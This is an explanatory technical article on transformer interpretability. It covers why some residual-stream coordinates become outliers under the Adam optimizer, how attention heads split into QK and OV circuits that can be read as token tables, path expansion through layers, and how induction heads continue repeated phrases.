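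Attention heads also need new methods, since convolutional networks have nothing quite like them. A convolution always uses the same relative positions, while an attention head resembles a convolution whose positions depend on the text. The circuits that determine those positions are also bilinear, whereas those in InceptionV1 are linear. In a linear circuit, doubling an earlier feature doubles its contribution to a later neuron's sum. In a bilinear circuit, each weight applies to a pair of features, one at each of two tokens, and their strengths multiply. A grid of excitatory and inhibitory weights into a single neuron cannot represent this interaction. For example, if the features have strengths 3 and 2 and their weight is 0.5, they contribute 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. If either feature is absent, they contribute 0.

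The stream's linearity does make connections between distant components easier to calculate. InceptionV1's researchers used expanded weights to trace connections across a bottleneck, but these weights were only approximate because they ignored a ReLU. The residual stream has no ReLU, so multiplying an early component's write matrix by a later component's read matrix gives the direct connection between them exactly, apart from the scaling in layer normalization, however many layers lie in between. In the two-coordinate example, this connection was 2 both before and after the rotation.

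Researchers can safely ask questions about the residual stream whose answers do not depend on the choice of axes. A rotation changes coordinates but preserves lengths, angles and dot products, and it maps any subspace (a plane through the origin, for instance) to another of the same dimension. One such question is how much of the stream the token vectors take up. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the embeddings and unembeddings. In large models, both were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves most of the stream free for other information.

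The logit lens, a method from the blogger nostalgebraist, also avoids reading single coordinates. It applies the model's unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, and gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing these scores across layers shows how the prediction develops. Rotating the stream doesn't change the scores, because the unembedding rotates with it, and the scores have a privileged basis, because each one belongs to a token. However, they describe the stream only in terms of next-token predictions, and information meant for a later attention head may not resemble a prediction. Elhage and his co-authors instead treated the stream as a sum of contributions and studied the weights behind each one.

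### Some coordinates do stand out in practice

The rotation argument implies that, if training picks the axes of the stream arbitrarily, each strong feature in a trained model should point in an arbitrary direction and be spread over many coordinates. In a stream with d coordinates, a typical coordinate would hold about 1/√d of the feature's size. For 1,280 coordinates, that is just under 3 percent, so no single coordinate should be much larger than the rest.

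Trained models violate this prediction. Tim Dettmers reported that some residual-stream coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than any other. His observation prompted Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) to investigate why some axes were special even though all were mathematically equivalent. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, they acknowledged that the earlier claim about coordinates was "false in practice".

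The experiment used a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates, run on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. Any value above 6 or below −6 counted as an outlier, a threshold taken from Dettmers. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced an outlier at least once. The number grew with depth. Other thresholds gave qualitatively similar results.

A count like this depends on the threshold, so they also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Take one token's stream vector, treat its coordinates as a sample of numbers, and compute

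kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − m)²)²

where m is the average of the coordinates. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few large values. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

Without a privileged basis, the residual stream's coordinates should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a normal distribution. A standard way to choose a random direction in a high-dimensional space is to draw each coordinate separately from a normal distribution and then rescale the vector to the desired length. The coordinates of a random direction are therefore approximately normally distributed. If every feature points in a random direction, the stream is a sum of such vectors, and its coordinates should also look normally distributed, because sums of independent normal variables are normal.

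To see how an outlier affects the test, suppose a stream has 101 coordinates, of which 45 are 1, 55 are −1 and one is 10. The average is 0. The average fourth power is (10,000 + 100) / 101 = 100, and the average square is (100 + 100) / 101, or about 1.98. The kurtosis is 100 / 1.98², which is about 25.5. A random rotation keeps the vector's length the same but spreads the large value across all the coordinates. A typical coordinate is then around 1.4 in size, and the kurtosis is close to 3.

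On the real model, Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis of the residual-stream vectors over many tokens and found values far above 3. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3. Anyone who runs the test on a new model can use this comparison to check that the high value comes from the particular axes rather than something unusual about the vectors as a whole.

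A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. Features could align with the axes and still produce a kurtosis of 3 if their strengths were normally distributed. The authors think this is unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most tokens, which would give the distribution heavy tails.

### Layer normalization and rounding errors

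Layer normalization was an obvious possible cause, because it is the only operation on the stream that treats the axes differently from other directions. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Subtracting the mean turns (5, 3) into (1, −1), which removes the vector's component along (1, 1). That direction is defined by the axes, and the learned scales also act along them.

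To test this explanation, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model with a version that has neither property. It skips the subtraction and uses a single learned scale α for all coordinates:

output = α · x / RMS(x)

RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared coordinate. It depends only on the vector's length, so the operation gives equivalent results in every rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the old one and still had outliers, with tails that were, if anything, slightly heavier. Kaul and colleagues later made the same kind of replacement in GPT-2 models, and the outliers remained there too.

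Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested another explanation, based on rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between representable numbers grow with size. In a common 16-bit format, adding 0.5 to 2,048 gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,048.5. A network might therefore benefit from keeping its very large features in separate coordinates, so that small features are not lost to rounding.

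The model with the modified normalization allowed a direct test of this idea, because in theory its stream could be rotated without changing its function. The researchers multiplied a random rotation into every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. If the model relied on keeping large and small features apart, mixing them should have increased the loss, the model's prediction error. The rotations did increase the loss on average, but only by a tiny amount compared with the total of about 3.02. Training with a different random seed changed the loss much more.

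This left open the possibility that rounding mattered during training, when the model also has to compute gradients. They therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in from the start. In the "shared rotation" model, every component reads from and writes to the stream through the same rotation, so all the components compute in one basis while the stream stores its vectors in another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a basis.

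Both models learned as well as the original, and the stream in both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so a transformer evidently doesn't need outlier coordinates in its stream to perform well. The two models differed in the rotated vectors that the MLP layers read. In the shared rotation model, these vectors had tails as heavy as in the original. In the independent rotations model, the tails were slight, and clearest in the early layers.

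The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers compute, rather than those in which the stream stores its values. They also require many layers to compute in the same axes, because a single layer produces only a small effect. Rounding in the stream explains neither finding, though the paper describes the case against rounding as strong but not conclusive.

### The optimizer as the cause

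After normalization and rounding were ruled out, the most likely remaining cause was Adam, the method most researchers use to train transformers. Training computes a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, in both direction and rate. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight, so weights with small gradients get larger steps than they would under SGD.

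These separate step sizes make Adam sensitive to the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (2, 1). Ignoring overall sign and step size, SGD moves along (2, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size and moves along (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is about (0.71, 2.12). SGD's step, rotated back, is again (2, 1). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in the new axes, but rotated back this is about (1.41, 0), a different direction from its step in the original axes. Training with Adam can therefore give a model a preferred basis, even if the model could compute the same thing in any basis.

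In 2023, Elhage and colleagues inferred by elimination that Adam was the cause, but they could not be sure because an unidentified mechanism might also be at work. Kaul and colleagues tested this directly by training a series of GPT-2 models on a large collection of web text and changing only the optimizer. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. It was 70 with RMSProp, which resembles Adam but keeps only the running average of squared gradients, so separate step sizes for each parameter are enough to produce outliers.

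SGD trains transformers poorly, and in these experiments the SGD model converged slowest and made the worst predictions, so it may have lacked outliers because it hadn't learned enough to develop them. A transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, is small enough to train with SGD until it reaches the same loss as with Adam, although that takes about 16 times as many steps. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises above 100 with Adam but stays near 0 throughout training with SGD, so at least in this model, worse performance does not explain the lack of outliers.

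*From Attention to Activation* then tests an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's advantages but rotates the gradients before computing the running averages, so that the step sizes belong to axes unrelated to the model's. If Adam's choice of axes causes the outliers, this rotation should remove them without making training worse, and it did. Combined with the modified softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

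Their practical motive was compression. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits means dividing their range into fewer levels, and a few huge values stretch the range so much that ordinary values round to the same level. A basic 4-bit compression of the weights raised GPT2-Medium's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.8 to 2,435. In a model of the same size that they trained with both changes, perplexity rose only from 16.3 to 17.1.

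The evidence that Adam is the main cause of the outlier coordinates is considerably stronger than in 2023, but how it causes them is less clear. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the largest weights in the affected models act on these coordinates, so Adam must have given those weights unusually large updates. This doesn't explain why these particular coordinates become outliers, or how the layers come to share them.

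### Can a researcher read the outlier coordinates as features?

Outlier coordinates are an exception to the claim that all axes of the stream are alike, but they are so few that they give little support for reading the stream neuron by neuron. In a typical layer, only 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates are outliers, so more than 95 percent never cross the threshold. The kurtosis of the whole vector is little help in understanding these remaining coordinates, because a few extreme values can produce nearly all of it. Kaul and his co-authors analyze a simplified model with one outlier and otherwise normal values, in which the kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates if the outlier is large enough. A stream can therefore have a kurtosis in the hundreds even when almost all of its axes are arbitrary.

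The outliers don't behave much like features either. A curve detector is useful because it fires for some photographs and not for others. In the models Kaul et al. examined, the same coordinates held outliers for every input and at every position in the text. They hypothesize that these coordinates are an artifact of the optimizer and don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

This is plausible but goes further than their experiments. A value that is always large can still vary a little, and the variation could carry information. A constant value can also be useful. The 2021 paper mentions that a coordinate fixed at 1 can replace all the biases in a model, because any component that reads from it receives a constant. An outlier coordinate could play a similar role without representing a property of the text. The rotation experiments do establish that a model does not need to keep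 such a signal on an axis of the stream. The shared rotation model had heavy tails in the basis where its layers compute but none in the stream's own coordinates, and it performed just as well.

That model also shows that the kurtosis test alone cannot rule out special directions. Its stream had a kurtosis of 3 but still contained special directions, which lay at an angle to the axes. Likewise, removing outliers with a different optimizer shows that the axes no longer stand out, but other directions still might.

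A researcher who suspects that a particular coordinate represents something can still test it as one candidate direction among many, by comparing it with random directions in the same stream. If the passages that make coordinate 700 large have no more in common than those for a random direction, there is no basis for naming the coordinate. If they do have more in common, the next step is to change the coordinate and see whether the model's behavior changes as the name would predict. An outlier coordinate may be worth testing for that reason, but its being an outlier doesn't show what it represents.

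Outlier coordinates can also distort analyses that are not about them, such as comparisons between tokens. Suppose two tokens have a value of 20 in the same coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 10. The cosine similarity of the full vectors, a common measure of how closely two directions agree, is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. The tokens look closely related, although they share only one value, which may be large for every token. Rotating the stream does not help, because it leaves the angle between the vectors unchanged. Subtracting the average stream vector over many tokens first removes the constant part, and the comparison then shows whether any similarity remains.

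## Splitting an attention head into its QK and OV circuits

The coordinates of an attention head's queries, keys and values are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream, so inspecting them one at a time reveals little. The head's four weight matrices become readable when multiplied in pairs. The QK product determines where the head attends, and the OV product determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues used this split in 2021 to turn the weights of small transformers into tables of tokens.

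### Deriving the two products

Textbook descriptions treat the heads in a layer as one unit. Each head produces a short result vector r for every token, the layer stacks these vectors end to end, and one large output matrix multiplies the stack. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer as a sum:

W_O · [r₁; r₂; …] = W_O¹r₁ + W_O²r₂ + …

Each head therefore adds its own vector to the stream, and no head needs the output of another head in the same layer.

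Within one head, let xⱼ be the stream vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ the share of its attention that token i gives to token j. The head computes its output in three steps:

1. It turns each stream vector into a value: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. It mixes the values according to the attention pattern: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
3. It turns the mixture into an output: hᵢ = W_O rᵢ.

Substituting each step into the next gives

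hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The attention pattern A acts only across positions, and the matrix W_O W_V acts on the vector at every position in the same way. Elhage and colleagues write the combined operation as A ⊗ W_O W_V.

The pattern itself comes from scores, the dot products of queries qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and keys kⱼ = W_K xⱼ:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

Softmax then turns the scores into attention shares. The scores depend on the stream only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. *SVD-Attention* (2026) starts from this observation to remove parts of the product that real inputs never use.

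Most of the 2021 models had 12 heads and a stream of 768 coordinates, with 64 coordinates per head. W_V shrinks a stream vector from 768 numbers to 64, and W_O expands the result back to 768. W_O W_V is a 768 × 768 matrix with a rank of at most 64, so the head can read from only 64 dimensions of the stream and write to only 64. W_Qᵀ W_K also has a rank of at most 64.

### From arbitrary axes to tokens

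Neither product depends on the head's internal axes. If a rotation R acts on both queries and keys, the new product is

(RW_Q)ᵀ(RW_K) = W_Qᵀ RᵀR W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

because RᵀR cancels. A rotation S of the values cancels in the same way: (W_O Sᵀ)(S W_V) = W_O W_V. Two heads that differ only in these rotations have the same products, although their individual matrices look unrelated.

The rows and columns of the products still refer to stream coordinates, which have no fixed meaning. Multiplying on through the embedding W_E, which has one column per token, and the unembedding W_U, which has one row per token, removes this last dependence:

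QK circuit: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV circuit: W_U W_O W_V W_E

Rotating the residual stream changes every factor in the QK and OV circuits but leaves both products the same. Each entry of the QK circuit's matrix is the attention score between a current token and an earlier one. Each entry of the OV circuit's matrix is how much attending fully to a source token would add to the logit of a possible next token.

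*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the QK half of a head legible, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV half opaque, because the coordinates of a value vector need not correspond to anything a person can name. This is true of the head's internal activations. However, a plotted pattern covers only one text, while the token-by-token QK matrix covers every pair of tokens. The rows and columns of the token-by-token OV matrix also correspond to tokens, even though the value coordinates in between have no names.

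### Reading skip-trigrams from a one-layer model

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers, no other layer acts between the embedding and a head, or between the head and the unembedding. The head's QK and OV matrices therefore describe it completely, apart from layer normalization and position. To read them, a researcher picks a source token, finds the current (destination) tokens with the highest QK scores for it, and then finds the next tokens with the highest OV entries for it. The three tokens form a skip-trigram, written [source] … [destination][next], where the source can be anywhere earlier in the text.

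One skip-trigram in the 2021 models is Israel … K → nes, which makes sense to a reader who knows that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues recommend typing puzzling trigrams into a search engine. Other skip-trigrams reflect how the tokenizer splits text. The word " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but after an opening quotation mark the name becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This is a form of copying, which takes up much of the capacity of most heads in these models.

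A few heads attend mainly by position, such as to the current or previous token. The models add position information to the queries and keys but not to the residual stream, so the token-by-token QK matrix omits it and poorly predicts where these heads attend.

The main practical difficulty is the size of the matrices. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has 50,000 × 50,000 entries, or 2.5 billion, and a model with 12 heads has 24 such matrices. Their low rank makes the computation manageable, because a researcher can store the OV circuit as two smaller factors, W_U W_O (50,000 × 64) and W_V W_E (64 × 50,000). Together these have 6.4 million entries, and multiplying the first by one column of the second gives all the OV entries for one source token.

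This shortcut reduces the computation but not the number of entries a person would have to read. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. They know what any entry means, but nobody could hold all of them in mind. A model with a tiny vocabulary avoids this problem. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trains a two-layer attention-only model with 32 tokens and 32 positions and presents its weights, indexed by token and position, as a complete description of what the model does.

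### Freezing the attention pattern

It may seem artificial to read the two circuits separately, since the source token affects both. The 2021 paper justifies the separation with a thought experiment. Run the model on a text and save every attention pattern, then run it again with the saved patterns in place of newly computed ones. In a one-layer model, the logits at position i in the second run are

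logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ over heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_O W_V W_E) tⱼ

where tⱼ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for token j and zeros elsewhere. The first term is the current token's direct effect on the prediction. Since the A values are now constants, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, again ignoring the scaling in layer normalization. A source token's contribution through one head is its attention share multiplied by its OV entry.

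Freezing the attention scores splits the output for a given text into contributions, but does not predict how the output would change if the text changed. If "keep" were replaced with "bear", the frozen run would change only the OV contribution, while in the real model the attention scores would change too. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of moving different information from the effect of attending to different positions.

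The formula also explains why attention alone is a poor measure of importance. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites Jain and Wallace's finding that attention weights correlate weakly with the importance of the inputs. A head can give most of its attention to a token whose value vector is close to zero and so write almost nothing. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it.

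### Why "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … at mind"

A head that learns two correct phrases can be forced to learn two wrong ones. Suppose it attends to "keep" with a share of 0.5 when the current token is "in", and with the same share when the current token is "at". Suppose also that its OV circuit has an entry of 2 from "keep" to "mind" and 2 from "keep" to "bay". The head then adds the following to the logits:

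| Current token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| at | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

"Keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" both gain 1, as they should, but so do "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The attention share depends on the source and the current token, and the OV entry depends on the source and the next token. No weight in the head depends on all three tokens, so the head cannot raise "mind" only after "in".

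The rest of the model can reduce the damage. A second head could handle "at bay" separately, but that would use up a head. The direct term can make "bay" less likely after "in", but it does so whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in the expanded weights and think accepting them is probably a good trade for the model, though they did not measure how much the errors worsen its predictions. The weights show plainly why "keep" makes "in bay" more likely, which would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

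### Testing for copying with eigenvalues

Since nobody can read billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary that would identify copying heads automatically. They used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit M. An eigenvector v is a mixture of tokens that M only rescales:

Mv = λv

If λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. In practice an eigenvector has both positive and negative entries, so it describes two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. With a positive λ, attending to a token in one group raises the logits of that group and lowers those of the other. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so mostly positive eigenvalues are unlikely to arise by chance.

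The low rank also makes the eigenvalues easier to compute, because the non-zero eigenvalues of the huge matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E are the same as those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 × 64. Judged by these eigenvalues, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the expanded weights.

Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token, as an invented OV circuit with two tokens shows:

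```
           source A   source B
next A        -1          2
next B        -3          4
```

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A lowers A's logit by 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens promote themselves on average. Examples like this can occur when the eigenvectors are not at right angles.

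Researchers could instead look directly at the diagonal, or count how often a token promotes itself more than any other token. These measures also pointed to copying, but "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" regards none of the measures as a full definition. It also reports that some heads in slightly larger models copy gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens, which helps with pronouns and verb endings.

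### Where the QK matrix misleads

QK scores are not comparable between current tokens. Suppose "in" has scores of 4, 2 and 1 for three earlier tokens, and "at" has scores of 14, 12 and 11 for the same three. Softmax depends only on the differences within each set, so both tokens give about 84 percent of their attention to the first earlier token. Ranking current tokens by their scores for a fixed source token, as the procedure for skip-trigrams requires, would wrongly suggest that "at" attends to that earlier token much more strongly than "in" does.

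Elhage and colleagues see no clearly correct way to normalize the scores. Fixing the current token and ranking the sources is safer, but the attention a source receives still depends on the other tokens in the text. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) therefore analyzes relative attention, which compares the score of the attended token with the scores of the other keys.

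One head can also perform a function that another lacks. An entry near zero in one head's OV circuit may mean only that another head attends to the same token and already provides the link. Finding no link between two tokens in a single head therefore does not show that the model has none.

Rotary position encoding, which *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes as the default in many language models, causes a third problem. As *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) sets out, its rotations of the query and the key combine into one that depends only on the distance τ between the tokens, so the score becomes

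sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K) xⱼ

With rotary position embeddings, the head has a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. If a query and a key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and the rotation is 90 degrees per token of distance, their score is 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 1 and −1 at distance 2. The plain product W_Qᵀ W_K leaves out the rotation and gives 1 at all three distances.

Two heads can even have the same plain product and attend differently. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) applies the same shuffle to the rotary coordinates of W_Q and W_K, which leaves the plain product unchanged but assigns the coordinates to different rotation speeds. The plain product is less misleading for coordinates that rotate slowly. At one degree per token, the score in the example would still be about 0.98 at distance 10. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* cites earlier work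 that found Gemma-7B used fast rotations to attend by position and slow ones to carry meaning. If other models do the same, the plain product would be a reasonable first look at attention based on meaning, but a bad one at attention based on position.

### OV circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters

The largest test of direct reading concerns OV circuits. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) computed token-by-token OV matrices for every head in six models, from GPT-2 xl to Llama-3.1 70B, and checked them for 20 relations, such as country to capital. For the pair France and Paris, for example, they checked whether "Paris" was among the next tokens that the head promotes most for "France" (the top 10 in most models). A head counted as implementing a relation if at least 15 percent of the relation's pairs passed.

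This reading is approximate in a deep model, because earlier layers add to the token embeddings before a head receives them. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared it with what the heads do on text. They gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded which tokens each head's output promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores from the weights and the scores from the outputs had a correlation of 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when they made each head attend only to the word itself, but 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt. Some heads appear to do different things in different contexts, which cannot be determined from the OV matrix alone.

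Elhelo and Geva obtained causal evidence by removing heads from Pythia 12B. The full model named the right capital 97 percent of the time. Removing the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores reduced its accuracy to zero, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95 percent. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed.

To find functions they had not listed in advance, they also gave GPT-4o the strongest token mappings of 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern in 62 percent of the heads, such as mapping "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80 percent of cases, human judges agreed with it about whether there was a pattern. It described patterns least often in the early and last layers. Early heads may compute functions that pairs of tokens cannot express. The method does not cover QK circuits.

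### Reading QK circuits in trained models

The first layer of GPT-2 is a good place to read a QK circuit, because its input contains only token and position embeddings. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split this layer's attention scores into six terms, including one for the pair of tokens and one for the pair of positions. They also showed that a bias added to the keys has no effect on the attention weights, because it shifts all of the current token's scores equally.

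They then fixed the current token and ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens, which avoids comparing scores across queries. For "iens", the top two tokens in head 7 were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The head appears to help reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. Head 1 gave its highest scores to copies of the current token. The position terms favor nearby tokens, and on real text head 7 attended much as those terms predict. Head 1 mostly attended to the current token itself, because its token term outweighed the position terms.

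A whole head may still be the wrong unit to read. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and rotary encoding. They trained a decomposition of each weight matrix into a sum of simple components, few of which matter on any one input. An attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of query and key components, and the strength of each pair varies with the distance between the tokens.

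One head in this model looks like a standard previous-token head, but the query and key components behind that behavior have substantial weights in several heads, and in many of these heads they interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query components made no distinguishable difference. The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and different heads use that pair at different distances. A researcher reading one head's QK matrix would see only part of either behavior.

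Other researchers divide a head using singular value decomposition, which writes each product as a sum of terms, each with one input direction and one output direction. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), information passes between two tokens only when they match a pair of QK directions and the source token also matches a direction that the OV circuit reads. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that different directions within a single head have different functions, including one related to the start of a sequence. The decomposition needs no text, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies it to the OV circuits of CLIP, a model of images and captions.

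Singular directions are always at right angles to each other, but a model's features need not be, so a singular direction can mix several features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports a somewhat reassuring result from a toy model. After training, a single relevant pair of features produced one large term in the decomposition, though it did not early in training. Researchers can also split the scores among learned features instead of singular directions.

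As with InceptionV1, editing the weights is a stronger test of an interpretation than finding a plausible name. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines head 4.11, a previous-token head from a well-studied circuit for predicting which name completes a sentence. The paper identifies the QK components that best reproduce the attention from "went" back to "John" and then edits them. The edit reduces attention to the previous token at many positions, including ones not used to choose the components.

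## Multiplying layers out into end-to-end paths

In a one-layer model, a head's QK and OV circuits connect tokens directly to tokens. In a deeper model, a head reads a stream that earlier heads have added to, so information can reach it by several routes. Elhage and colleagues separate these routes using path expansion, which means writing the model as a product of layers and multiplying it out. The result is a sum with one term for each route from an input token to a logit.

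### From a product to a sum

The simplest transformer has no layers between the embedding and the unembedding. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is the one-hot vector for the current token. The prediction depends only on that token, so the model can at best approximate how often each token follows another. Larger transformers contain the same product as the direct path from embedding to unembedding. It often covers pairs that general grammatical rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

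An attention layer keeps the stream as it was and adds the outputs of its heads. With the attention patterns frozen, this amounts to multiplying the stream by

Id + Σ Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ

where Id leaves the stream unchanged, the sum runs over the layer's heads, and W_OV is short for W_O W_V. A model with two attention layers and no MLP layers therefore computes

logits = W_U · (Id + Σ Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ) · (Id + Σ Aᵍ ⊗ W_OVᵍ) · W_E · t

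with g for the first-layer heads and h for the second-layer heads. The brackets multiply out as in ordinary algebra, where (1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ba. If each layer has 12 heads, each bracket has 13 terms and the product has 13² = 169:

| Route | Term | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from embedding to unembedding | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | 1 |
| Through one head in either layer | Aʰ ⊗ W_U W_OVʰ W_E | 24 |
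| Through a first-layer head, then a second-layer head | (Aʰ Aᵍ) ⊗ W_U W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ W_E | 144 |

In each term, only the part before the ⊗ sign depends on the text. The part after it is a fixed token-by-token table, which a researcher can read like the OV circuit of a one-layer model.

Elhage and colleagues call the pair of heads in a two-head term a virtual attention head, because the pair has its own attention pattern and OV matrix. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token with a weight of 0.8, and a second-layer head does so with a weight of 0.5. Together they move information from two tokens back with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The researchers often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already move information from two tokens back.

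### Virtual weights and three kinds of composition

When a path passes from one component to a later one, the virtual weight between them is the product W_I W_O, where W_O is the earlier component's output weights and W_I is the later component's input weights. It measures how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote.

Virtual weights help because so many neurons communicate through the same stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, and the later layers contain just as many neurons that read from it. The stream adds the earlier neurons' outputs together, but a virtual weight isolates the connection from one earlier neuron to one later neuron.

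The direct path leaves out what other components do to the message on the way. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear old information from the stream by writing its negative. Suppose an early component writes (3, 0) and a late one reads with (2, 0), so the direct path contributes 6. If a component in between reads the message and adds (−3, 0), the path through that component contributes −6, and the late component receives 0. The sum over both paths is correct, but the direct path alone would wrongly suggest that the early component strongly influences the late one.

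An attention head has three sets of input weights, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the current token's query, and in K-composition it enters a source token's key. Both change which tokens the later head attends to. In V-composition, the output enters the value, which changes the information the later head moves but not its attention pattern.

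Freezing the attention patterns hides Q- and K-composition, so only V-composition appears among the 169 terms. Finding the other two requires expanding the second-layer head's attention score, xᵢᵀ W_QKʰ xⱼ, where W_QK is short for W_Qᵀ W_K. Both stream vectors contain the embedding plus the outputs of 12 first-layer heads, so the score also has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One compares the two tokens directly, 12 involve only Q-composition, 12 involve only K-composition, and 144 involve both. Each of the 12 second-layer heads has its own set of these terms.

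### Scoring composition

Elhage and colleagues reduce each possible connection between two heads to a single number. For K-composition, the score is

‖W_QKʰ W_OVᵍ‖ / (‖W_QKʰ‖ · ‖W_OVᵍ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QKʰ instead, and V-composition uses W_OVʰ. If the later head ignores everything the earlier head writes, the product of the matrices is zero and so is the score.

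Two unrelated heads will still overlap a little by chance. In a stream with d coordinates, random matrices typically score about 1/√d, which is 0.036 for most of the 2021 models, whose streams have 768 coordinates. The researchers therefore subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored well below this baseline.

The original diagram for this model showed only one kind of substantial composition, in which a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token fed the keys of several second-layer heads. The researchers later corrected the diagram, but this connection remained.

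### How an induction head continues a repeated phrase

The second-layer heads in that connection are induction heads. They look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If the text so far is "red fox ran red", an induction head at the last position should attend to "fox" and raise its logit.

The following table uses invented scores. The third column shows the information that the previous-token head has added to the stream at each position.

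| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Attention score from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | nothing useful | 0 |
| 1 | red | "start marker came before" | 0 |
| 2 | fox | "red came before" | 5 |
| 3 | ran | "fox came before" | 0 |
| 4 | red | "ran came before" | 0 |

The induction head computes its query at position 4 from the current token, "red". It computes its keys from the information in the third column, so the key at position 2 also represents "red". The query and key match, giving position 2 a score of 5. The other four positions score 0, so position 2 gets about 97 percent of the attention. The head's OV circuit then reads the token at position 2, which is "fox". If the circuit's entry from "fox" to "fox" is 4, the head adds about 3.9 to the logit of "fox".

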